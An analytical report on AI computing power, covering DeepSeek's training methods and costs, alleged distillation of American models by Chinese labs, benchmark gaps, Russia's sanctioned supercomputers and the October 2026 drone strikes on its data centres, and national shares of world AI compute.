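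The design still requires all 671 billion parameters to be held in memory across the chips, which must keep sending tokens to whichever chip holds the right sub-network. DeepSeek had to do this on H800 chips, whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with US export rules. Its engineers let each token use sub-networks on at most four machines, and scheduled the work so that chips sent one batch of data while computing another.

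DeepSeek also ran most of V3's large multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H800 does twice as fast as 16-bit. Eight bits can represent only a few distinct values, so one unusually large number can cause the numbers scaled with it to round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, which limits this error to that block, and added up the results at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

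Because each token took little computing to process, DeepSeek could train on four times as much text as TII had used for Falcon. It also raised the share of mathematics and code, the subjects in which Falcon was weakest.

The gain from V3 to R1 came mostly from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, and had it write a group of answers to each one. The training then made answers more likely or less likely according to how they compared with the rest of their group:

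advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Comparing answers within a group saves memory because it removes the need for a second large model to judge how well the first is doing. An experimental version that had seen no example solutions improved from 15.6% to 71% on a US mathematics competition, according to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1. By the estimates in the table, the updated R1 used about a fifth more compute than V3 and scored nine points higher.

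### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and many news reports compared this with the entire budgets of American laboratories. The figure is 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to long texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

The number of hours is believable, because it implies that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second during pre-training. That is 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is normal for a well-run cluster. The price is also close to what Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024.

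DeepSeek's technical report states that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of building the reasoning model that wrote some of V3's post-training examples. If the final run used a fifth of the project's computing, a plausible share for such models, renting the chips for the whole project would have cost about $28 million. Buying the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost about $72 million at Colossus's price per chip. V3 was still cheap by American standards, but a laboratory starting from nothing could not have produced it for $5.6 million.

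### Methods that everyone can use

V3 beat GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the compute, 21 months later. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of nearly three a year, and probably more, since V3 was the better model. Chinese laboratories contributed to this progress and also used methods developed elsewhere. Google researchers had built very large mixture-of-experts models years before DeepSeek did. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that an American researcher had published. In its own tests, Moonshot had found that Muon needed about half the compute of the standard method.

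Shared methods make good models cheap for everyone, so they cannot explain the small gap alone. Suppose two laboratories use equally good methods and one has less compute. It has to wait for methods to improve until its smaller budget is enough:

lag in years = ln(ratio of compute) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If compute efficiency improved threefold a year, Moonshot would have needed 2.2 years to match GPT-5 with that much less compute. If it improved tenfold a year, Moonshot would have needed about one year. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index in less than six months, and two points represent only another month or two of progress. Either Moonshot used its compute much better than OpenAI did, or it had help from elsewhere, or the index overstates Kimi's ability.

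Some of that help comes from learning which ideas work, which doesn't require copying a model's answers. OpenAI showed its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing the training method, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had to run the failed experiments as well as the successful ones. If experiments take up most of a laboratory's compute, knowing the right direction saves a follower a lot of it.

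### Training on American models' answers

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. A laboratory sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and uses them as training examples. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

Anthropic has published the largest allegations of distillation. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold almost 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it alleged five campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, and attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba (Begeek, 2026, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*). Anthropic linked another campaign to Moonshot.

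Even 200 million exchanges would supply only a small part of the text needed to pre-train a large model, but they could matter much more in post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples. The alleged Alibaba campaign was about a hundred times as large, though an exchange may be only one step of a longer task. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can improve a model substantially. The Emirati model K2 Horizon made a large gain on command-line tasks after it was fine-tuned on Chinese models' answers.

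Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. But Chinese documents also describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train Chinese ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 such papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

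China's commerce ministry said that official US claims of "industrial-scale" distillation had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). When *Nature* published DeepSeek's work on R1 in 2025, the company said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The training data of any model trained on recent web text quite likely contains such answers, and DeepSeek's statement does not show what other laboratories did in 2026.

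Distillation is probably part of the reason Chinese models pick up new skills so quickly, especially in using software tools. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, which is the pattern distillation would produce. Distillation explains less about DeepSeek's V3, whose savings came from a design and number formats that the company documented in detail and other developers have since adopted.

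### Rented chips

Chinese laboratories also have more computing than a count of chips inside China suggests, because Chinese companies rent perhaps a million H100-equivalents abroad.

Renting chips abroad cannot explain why the final training runs were so small, because the compute estimates for DeepSeek and Kimi depend on the number of parameters and tokens, which are the same wherever the chips are. Extra chips allow for more experiments, more reinforcement learning and larger runs later. Training Kimi K3 probably took a little over 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times as much as Kimi K2 a year earlier. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do that in about two months, so one fairly large foreign data centre would be enough.

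*Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop K3 and improperly extracted capabilities from American models. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Most renting of computing power abroad was also legal, so it needed no secrecy and may have helped more than smuggling.

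### Tests that flatter followers

In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests and found the model eight months behind, so six months of that gap depended on who chose the tests.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
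| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Selected by CAISI from a university platform | 71% | 32% |

CAISI ran GPQA Diamond with the recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published result, so DeepSeek did not invent its scores. The more likely problem is that developers tune their models towards well-known public tests, and those behind the frontier do so more. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimate of the gap may be too low. CAISI has an American point of view, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

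Old public tests also make the leading models look closer together because they all score near the top, which is one reason to be careful with gaps stated as percentages. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% gap in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), but neither figure can be converted into a lead in months.

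Kimi K3's standing against American models varies widely by test. In July it took first place in a ranking of web-page coding based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, where some American models scored close to 90%, The Decoder reports. In a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of that test's benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

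A large gap in scores can reflect a short lag. American models had improved very quickly at hacking that spring, so a model a few months behind them scored much worse. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that K3 had eliminated most of China's assumed lag of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, which fits the other evidence better.

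### Where the shortage hurts

The shortage of compute first affects pre-training and the experiments that precede it. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute, and said it planned to use more. Better methods help less with this weakness than with reasoning, since facts must appear in the training text and be stored in the model's parameters. A laboratory with few spare chips must also test fewer ideas, or test them on smaller models and hope that the results hold for larger ones.

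Serving customers is a more visible problem. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot suspended new Kimi subscriptions within days of K3's launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. K3 adds to the load because it tends to write more tokens per task than its American rivals when run at high effort, which is how it gets its best scores.

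Low prices make the computing shortage worse by attracting users. DeepSeek charges $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and CAISI found it cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing the weights eases the shortage somewhat because foreign companies can run the models on their own Nvidia chips, but those companies keep most of the revenue.

A shortage of computing could also slow new releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart. It expects major releases to be 12 months or more apart if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The warning followed a US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres. Moonshot has an interest in how Washington sees such rules, but if it had wanted to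 discourage them, it would more likely have played down the harm.

If Moonshot released a major model every year instead of every six months, its latest model would be six months old on average rather than three. The average lag would grow by about three months rather than double, provided each new model were as close to the frontier on its first day as before. The lag just before each release would grow by six months, or seven points on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace. The loss would be greater if Moonshot also had to make its models smaller, or if American laboratories blocked distillation at the same time.

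## What AI computing does Russia have, and what holds it back?

Russia's six best-known AI machines together have the arithmetic speed of about 1,700–2,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of Colossus 2's capacity. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat language model, owns two, and the internet company Yandex, which develops YandexGPT, owns three. Western sanctions on chips are the main reason the total is so small. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit both data centres that housed Yandex's machines, though Yandex says the machines survived.

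### Six machines

| System | Owner | Made public | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sberbank | 2019 | 1,200 Nvidia V100s | 150 |
| Christofari Neo | Sberbank | 2021 | 792 Nvidia A100s | 250 |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | 1,592 Nvidia A100s | 500 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | 1,088 Nvidia A100s | 340 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2021 | 1,096 Nvidia A100s | 350 |
| MSU-270 | Moscow State University | 2023 | Nvidia, number uncertain | 100–400 |

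Sberbank and Yandex disclosed the hardware in the first five machines. Moscow State University announced 400 petaflop/s of "AI" performance for MSU-270 without stating the precision. That is equivalent to about 400 Nvidia H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but only about 100 if the university used Nvidia's highest advertised 8-bit figure, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation.

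Yandex's three machines have 3,776 A100s in total, slightly fewer than the 4,096 that the Technology Innovation Institute rented to train Falcon 180B. Running together at 40% of peak speed, they would need about three months to repeat the Falcon run and at least 16 months for a run the size of Kimi K3's. These estimates are optimistic because the machines were at two sites.

Chervonenkis was 19th in the TOP500 before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By October 2026 it had dropped to 101st and Christofari Neo was 167th, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Chervonenkis fell because other countries kept building supercomputers; neither Russian machine had become slower.

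The table gives a minimum, since Russian companies may own chips they have not disclosed, and Sberbank's GigaChat Ultra Preview suggests that they do. The model has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion for each token, so it is nearly the same size as DeepSeek-V3. Training it on as much text as DeepSeek used would take about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly eight months on both Christofari machines running nothing else. Sberbank may have used less text, but it more likely had other chips.

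### The 2030 target

In September 2023, trade press reports described plans for up to ten new Russian supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000–15,000 H100s. The official goal was much smaller. The revised national AI strategy that President Vladimir Putin signed in February 2024 aims to raise the combined speed of Russia's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflop/s in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop/s in 2030. The starting figure matches the total Linpack score of the Russian machines in the TOP500 at the time, and five Sberbank and Yandex machines account for nearly all of it.

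Russia would need about 24,000 more H100 chips to reach the target, assuming the same performance per chip as Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer. One large American data centre holds many times that number. At Colossus's price per chip, they would cost about $850 million, less than Sberbank earned in a typical month of 2024.

Russia has made little visible progress towards the target. In October 2026 KSL counted three operating supercomputers at Yandex and two at Sberbank, the same number as in 2021. MSU-270 is the only well-known addition, and few scientists can use it. The independent Russian outlet T-invariant found that even staff at the university's computing centre had no access. Katerina Tikhonova, widely described as Putin's daughter, reportedly oversees the machine.

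Russia's next large supercomputer is due in 2027 at Sberbank's data centre in Balakovo, on the Volga. Russian state media reported in 2024 that it would be the country's biggest. Sberbank signed the memorandum for the data centre in December 2020 and planned to install 120,000 servers, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Construction was due to finish in the first quarter of 2027, but a drone hit the site in October 2026.

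### Buying chips under sanctions

Nvidia stopped doing business in Russia in 2022, so Russian buyers of its advanced chips depend on middlemen. MSU-270 is the best-documented case. United24 Media's *Russia Builds Nvidia-Powered MSU-270 Supercomputer Restricted to Elite Circle* (2026) relays T-invariant's finding that Moscow State University bought the parts through a Chinese intermediary and that the procurement papers listed an invented brand, "SOLAR PEAK". T-invariant valued the machine at $37.4 million or more. That sum would buy over 1,000 H100s at Colossus's price, several times what MSU-270 appears to contain. The middleman's markup probably explains part of the difference, though the purchase may have included other equipment.

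Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that the difficulty of buying modern graphics processors was the biggest reason Russia lagged behind the United States and China in AI. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT expert, told Reuters that chips still arrive, but by indirect and expensive routes, and that buyers must first find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions. China has smuggled in hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents despite similar obstacles, but Russian buyers have less money, and those who use Chinese dealers compete with the dealers' Chinese customers. Chinese laboratories also rent computing from American clouds on a large scale, which sanctions largely prevent Russia from doing.

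Russia has no domestic substitute for foreign AI chips. Its best-known processor families, Baikal and Elbrus, are CPUs, and their designers relied on TSMC to make the advanced versions until the company stopped supplying them in 2022. Mikron, the leading Russian chipmaker, has production lines at around 90 nanometres, a technology that leading manufacturers introduced in the early 2000s. TSMC makes Nvidia's A100, already an old chip, with a 7-nanometre process. Russia is therefore much further from making its own AI chips than China is.

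Smaller chips reach Russia more easily. Russian customers used about six times as much cloud GPU capacity in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026). The most widely used GPU among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A company would need nine of them just to hold LLaMA-2 70B at normal precision. The A4000 is good enough for customer support, fraud detection and image recognition, the uses bne IntelliNews lists.

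### Sberbank's search for Chinese chips

In May 2026, while Putin was visiting China, Gref told Russian state television that he hoped Sberbank would be able to use Chinese chips for GigaChat (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). He did not name a chip. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Huawei's Ascend 950, so Sberbank would have to compete with them for it.

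Five months later Sberbank was still in talks with Chinese makers. Huawei has since postponed its wider sales abroad. Even so, Sberbank would not need many chips by Chinese standards. About 48,000 Ascend 950s, or 3% of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, would match the AI speed of 24,000 H100s. The Chinese government could probably arrange such a sale, but it would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies.

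Software would be the next difficulty. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters in June that the dominance of Nvidia's CUDA software was an even greater problem than buying chips. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend chips supports his view.

Running models is easier than training them. VTB, another large state-controlled bank, began deploying Chinese GPUs in March 2026 for image recognition, speech recognition and generative AI. Its deputy president, Vadim Kulik, reported strong performance "without significant modifications". These results come from VTB's own tests and do not cover training a large model, so they are better evidence that Sberbank could run GigaChat for users on Chinese chips than that it could train GigaChat's successor on them.

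### People, money and electricity

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, puts less emphasis on chips. He argues that weak property rights, the lack of independent courts and the emigration of specialists have held Russian technology back, and that the war and sanctions have made these problems worse. His best example is Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement in 2025 to supply AI computing to Microsoft. He argues that no global company would have signed such a contract with a firm in Russia, because Russian state agencies could demand access to its data.

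Nebius shows that people who learned their trade in Russia can build AI infrastructure when they have access to chips, foreign capital and foreign customers, though it is less clear which of the three mattered most. Kiselev's point about Russian founders choosing to work elsewhere is more convincing than his general claim that regimes run by a small circle of people are bound to stagnate technologically. That claim is too strong, because China and the UAE also concentrate power in few hands, and both have built better-documented models than Russia has.

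Russia could afford to reach its 2030 target, but not to make a serious attempt at the frontier. The Russian market for AI software was worth 25 billion roubles ($318 million) in 2025. The hardware for Colossus alone cost about 22 times as much, and Colossus has not been the leading machine for some time. OpenAI can borrow and raise money against the prospect of worldwide sales, while Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. In Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, Vedyakhin argues that heavy investment in AI infrastructure may never pay off and that Russia is immune to an AI bubble because it has not overinvested.

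Electricity is the least of these limits at present. Vedyakhin estimated that Russia's power sector as a whole needs 40 trillion roubles ($506 billion) for generation and 5 trillion for grids over 16 years. The 24,000 H100s needed for the 2030 target would draw about 35 megawatts of IT power, a little over half the 63 megawatts that Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives for Yandex's Kaluga site. A copy of Colossus 2 would need nearly the full output of one of the four reactors at the Balakovo nuclear plant, which is next to Sberbank's new data centre. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) indicates that Russian operators already have trouble getting power connections for new sites, but power would limit Russia's total AI computing only if the country could get far more chips.

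### The drone strikes of October 2026

Ukraine attacked four Russian data centres within a week.

| Date | Site | Owner | AI supercomputers there | What the owner reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Operations completely halted |
| Night of 8–9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | None of the three | Several modules completely disabled |
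| Night of 10–11 October | Vladimir region | Yandex | Galushkin | Site completely offline |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | One planned for 2027 | Attack confirmed, services normal |

*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Ukraine described the campaign as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Reuters said the attacks appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of sites fits both explanations. Three of the four sites housed, or were about to house, Russia's largest AI machines. The fourth, Kaluga, had none of the three supercomputers, but it was Yandex's biggest data centre and a good target for disrupting Russian business.

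The strikes left people unable to call taxis, make payments, order food or check their email, and took down banks, shops and news sites that rented space from Yandex. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains that Yandex used to practise shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the load to the other five. Now two were completely shut and a third was damaged. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode, which the analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors and changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

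Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) reports that Yandex at first could not say when its equipment would work again. By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data, and the other 3% was permanently lost. Most services were back by then, but the newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months. Amazon's recovery from the attacks on its Gulf data centres was similarly slow.

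The Moscow Times reports that the sites hit in October accounted for about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, a figure that covers data centres of every kind. The strikes put a much larger share than that of Russia's known AI computing out of service, because Yandex's three supercomputers make up 60–70% of the AI capacity of the six machines in the table.

Photographs suggest that the strike damaged Sberbank's Balakovo data centre, which was still under construction. The attack on the city also killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, according to the regional governor. Sberbank's services kept running, but the data centre presumably had few customers to lose, so this is weak evidence that Sberbank protects its data centres better than Yandex does. Some Russian commentators took it as proof, and the military blogger Alexander Kots called it "a great example" of what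 an owner can do.

### Did Yandex's supercomputers survive?

For more than two weeks, Yandex did not say what had happened to the three machines. On 15 October, T-invariant published interviews with four computing specialists who were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. The article appears in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

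The specialists based their assessment on how Yandex cools its servers. Its data centres use direct free cooling, in which fans draw in outside air, filter it and blow it across the equipment. This saves electricity, but during a fire it can carry soot to servers that the flames never reach. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so particles between closely spaced contacts can cause short circuits. Other combustion products corrode the metal. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and thought replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex had begun to add liquid cooling, which would give better protection, but the specialists doubted that it had finished doing so everywhere.

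Yandex gave a very different account on 26 October. It said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already moved them to new locations, where they would soon start work, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026). The company still planned to use them to train language models and run its services. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) adds that each machine will have its own site.

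Yandex's statement deserves more weight than the outside specialists' inference because Yandex knows the condition of its machines and the specialists did not, though it also has shareholders and customers to reassure. The specialists described how damage could have happened, but whether it did depends on where the fires were, how quickly the fans stopped and how well the filters worked. ServerNews reports the company's account as settling the matter. Better evidence would be the machines returning to the TOP500 with their old scores, or Yandex releasing a large new model on schedule. Even by Yandex's account, Russia's largest AI developer by known computing capacity lost the use of its main training machines for at least two and a half weeks.

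### Going underground

Russia's digital development ministry has since approved recommendations for protecting data centres against drones, including putting strategically important ones underground or in bunkers (Meduza, *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground*, 2026). Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, plans to build underground data centres and is discussing a joint one with the mining company Nornickel, sources told the newspaper Vedomosti (Meduza, *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers*, 2026). The ministry has also discussed protection with the military, and a decree from August 2026 lets the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities.

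Underground sites would be most useful for government records and for machines that Russia cannot replace, but they would probably lose much of the cheap outside-air cooling that Yandex relied on. Separating supercomputers, as Yandex decided to do with its three, is quicker and cheaper than building underground. It makes it harder for one strike to disable two machines at once, as happened at Sasovo, but the machines are also harder to use together for a single training run.

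### How good are GigaChat and YandexGPT?

In November 2025 Vedyakhin described GigaChat 2 MAX as comparable to "ChatGPT 4.0" and the new GigaChat Ultra Preview as equal to "ChatGPT 5.0". OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months earlier, so the second comparison implies a three-month lag. That is hard to reconcile with his estimate in the same interview that the United States and China were about six to nine months ahead of Russia. In October 2026 Sberbank still estimated the gap at "up to nine months".

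Sberbank made these comparisons itself, and no outside tester has published results for GigaChat like CAISI's for DeepSeek. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, so a nine-month lag would make GigaChat almost as good as one of China's strongest models. That is unlikely for a company with far fewer known chips. A more cautious guess, based on GigaChat Ultra's size, is that it would score around 133 on Epoch AI's index if Sberbank trained it about as well as DeepSeek trained V3. That is 17 points below GPT-5, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace. Better post-training could have closed some of that gap, as it did for DeepSeek's later models.

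Even if Vedyakhin was right about GPT-5, OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. Anyone in Russia with enough chips can also download and run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which roughly matches GPT-5.

YandexGPT is harder to assess because Yandex keeps its best versions closed. When Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025, it disclosed that it had started training from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. This was a sensible way to save computing, and MBZUAI did the same with K2 Think, but it weakens the claim that Russia has several fully independent models.

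### A club of seven?

Vedyakhin compared countries with their own large language models to the nuclear powers. He counted seven, including Russia, and considered the group effectively closed because joining now would be "extremely costly, almost impossible". He thought Russia needed two or three original models rather than "retrained foreign models".

If Sberbank's account of GigaChat is accurate, Russia is among the countries whose developers have trained a large model from scratch. YandexGPT 5 Pro would not meet Vedyakhin's condition. The group also has more than seven members, including the United States, China, Russia, the UAE, France (Mistral), Canada (Cohere), South Korea (LG and Upstage) and Switzerland, whose universities released Apertus in 2025.

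More countries can still develop their own AI models. Abu Dhabi's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon only 16 months after the institute opened. The UAE already had experience from Falcon and Jais, but a medium-sized country could still afford a project like this. Catching up with OpenAI, however, has become almost impossible for most countries.

Another reason the nuclear comparison fails is that a country without its own language model can download a very good one from China.

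### Are modest models enough?

Vedyakhin argues for national models in public services, healthcare and education. Officials cannot send confidential information to a foreign company's model, so they need one that runs on Russian machines. A system that answers questions about pensions or summarises medical notes in Russian can be a year or two behind the frontier and still save a lot of labour, and the Kremlin hopes AI will offset a shortage of workers.

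A ministry could run DeepSeek on its own servers without sending any data to China, so confidentiality alone does not require a Russian model. The stronger reasons for a domestic model are control over its output on politics and history, better performance in Russian, and insurance in case Chinese companies stop publishing their weights or hide unwanted behaviour in them. GigaChat can serve those purposes without being as capable as GPT-6.

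Much of Russia's military use of AI needs even less computing. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the V2U, a strike drone that Russian forces use at the front, carries AI software and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer normally used in robots and cameras. A model that recognises vehicles must fit on that module and run on battery power, so a larger training cluster would add little. Sanctions have also worked poorly here because small modules are cheap, common and easy to smuggle.

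Modest models work less well for hacking, code analysis and scientific research, where a few months of progress has recently made a large difference. In those fields Russia would do better with the best Chinese open-weight model than with GigaChat. It would still need chips to run that model for many users at once, and the strongest open models are very large. Inference chips may therefore be more useful to Russia than a new training machine, and they are the kind Huawei is best able to supply.

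## How large is the US lead in computing, and what could narrow it?

The United States has roughly eight times as much AI computing capacity within its borders as China and several hundred times as much as the UAE. Russia's known capacity is about 0.01% of the world's. The American lead over China probably grew in 2026, because American companies added chips faster than China could make, import or smuggle them. Slow grid connections could eventually limit American expansion, but for now China's chip shortage matters more.

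### Four countries side by side

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had 74.5% of the world's AI cluster performance, China 14.1% and the European Union 4.8%. The table below combines the American share with newer chip counts. Its figure for the world stock is the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold through 2025, according to Epoch AI.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Date | Basis |
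|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 15 million | 75% | Start of 2026 | Epoch AI's May 2025 share, applied to the world stock |
| China | about 1.8 million | 9% | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk's count of imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| UAE | about 26,000 | 0.1% | Late 2025 | Chips that Microsoft had US licences to bring in |
| Russia | 1,700–2,000 | 0.01% | Before October 2026 | Six publicly known machines |

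The first two rows count chips delivered, some of which still had no building or customer. The UAE and Russian figures are minimums. The UAE's should rise about tenfold once the first Stargate UAE buildings begin operating.

The American figure is the least direct of the four, since nobody has counted the chips. Epoch AI provides a partial check by tracking large data centres individually, using satellite images and permits. Those sites had 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of March 2026, about nine-tenths of it in the United States, so at least 4.7 million of the American total is well documented. Epoch AI looked hardest for American sites and its list covers only 26% of world capacity, so the nine-tenths can't be taken as the US share of world capacity.

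Newer estimates of China's share are below 14%. Epoch AI's database of chip imports implies about 10%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch AI's ownership data, but it measures the share in gigawatts, which overstates China's computing because Chinese chips use more power for the same computing. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* finds 10.8% for China and 77.6% for the United States, but it reuses Epoch AI's cluster data, so it isn't independent evidence. The methods differ too much to prove that China's share fell after May 2025, but the estimates make 15% look like the top of the plausible range for chips inside the country.

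### What the 2025 dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues built the dataset behind the May 2025 shares from public information. They ran automated Google searches, went through existing lists such as the TOP500, and worked back from well-known AI models to the clusters that had trained them. For each cluster, they looked up the chips, owner, location and starting date. They calculated the country shares from the 417 clusters whose country, date and 16-bit speed they could establish.

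This method finds only machines that their owners have discussed publicly. It captured 10–20% of the world's AI computing, with very uneven coverage. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset included 20–37% of all Nvidia H100s but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, and almost none of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. The omission of most Google chips is serious because Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment.

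The dataset has large gaps for China too, covering only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia had designed for sale there. These errors push the American and Chinese shares in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which error is larger. Epoch AI warns that any country's true share could easily differ from its estimate by five percentage points or more. A five-point error would still leave the United States far ahead of China, but it is larger than the share of any country below them.

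### How the UAE came second in the world

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* used the same dataset but reached a very different result. It ranked the UAE second, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents in eight clusters, and China seventh, with 400,000 in 230 clusters. The UAE's total was more than the world's chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

Six rows in Epoch AI's dataset reproduce the UAE figure almost exactly. All six are marked "Planned".

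| Entry | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 | 20.2 million | 2030 |
| Stargate UAE, second phase | 1,000 | 2.5 million | 2029 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 | 250,000 | 2026 |
| Three G42 and Microsoft sites | 160 | 85,000 | 2025 or not given |
| *Sum* | 6,360 | 23.1 million | |

The power in the rows also adds up to the ranking's 6.4 gigawatts. TRG evidently added every row without checking whether the site existed. It also counted one campus several times, because the first three rows are successive stages of it. The first 200 megawatts appear in all three, so the ranking gave the campus 6.2 gigawatts when even the announced plan was for 5.

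In mid-November 2025, Epoch AI still put Stargate UAE's working capacity at zero. If all of Microsoft's licensed chips had arrived by then, the ranking overstated the UAE's known capacity by a factor of about 900.

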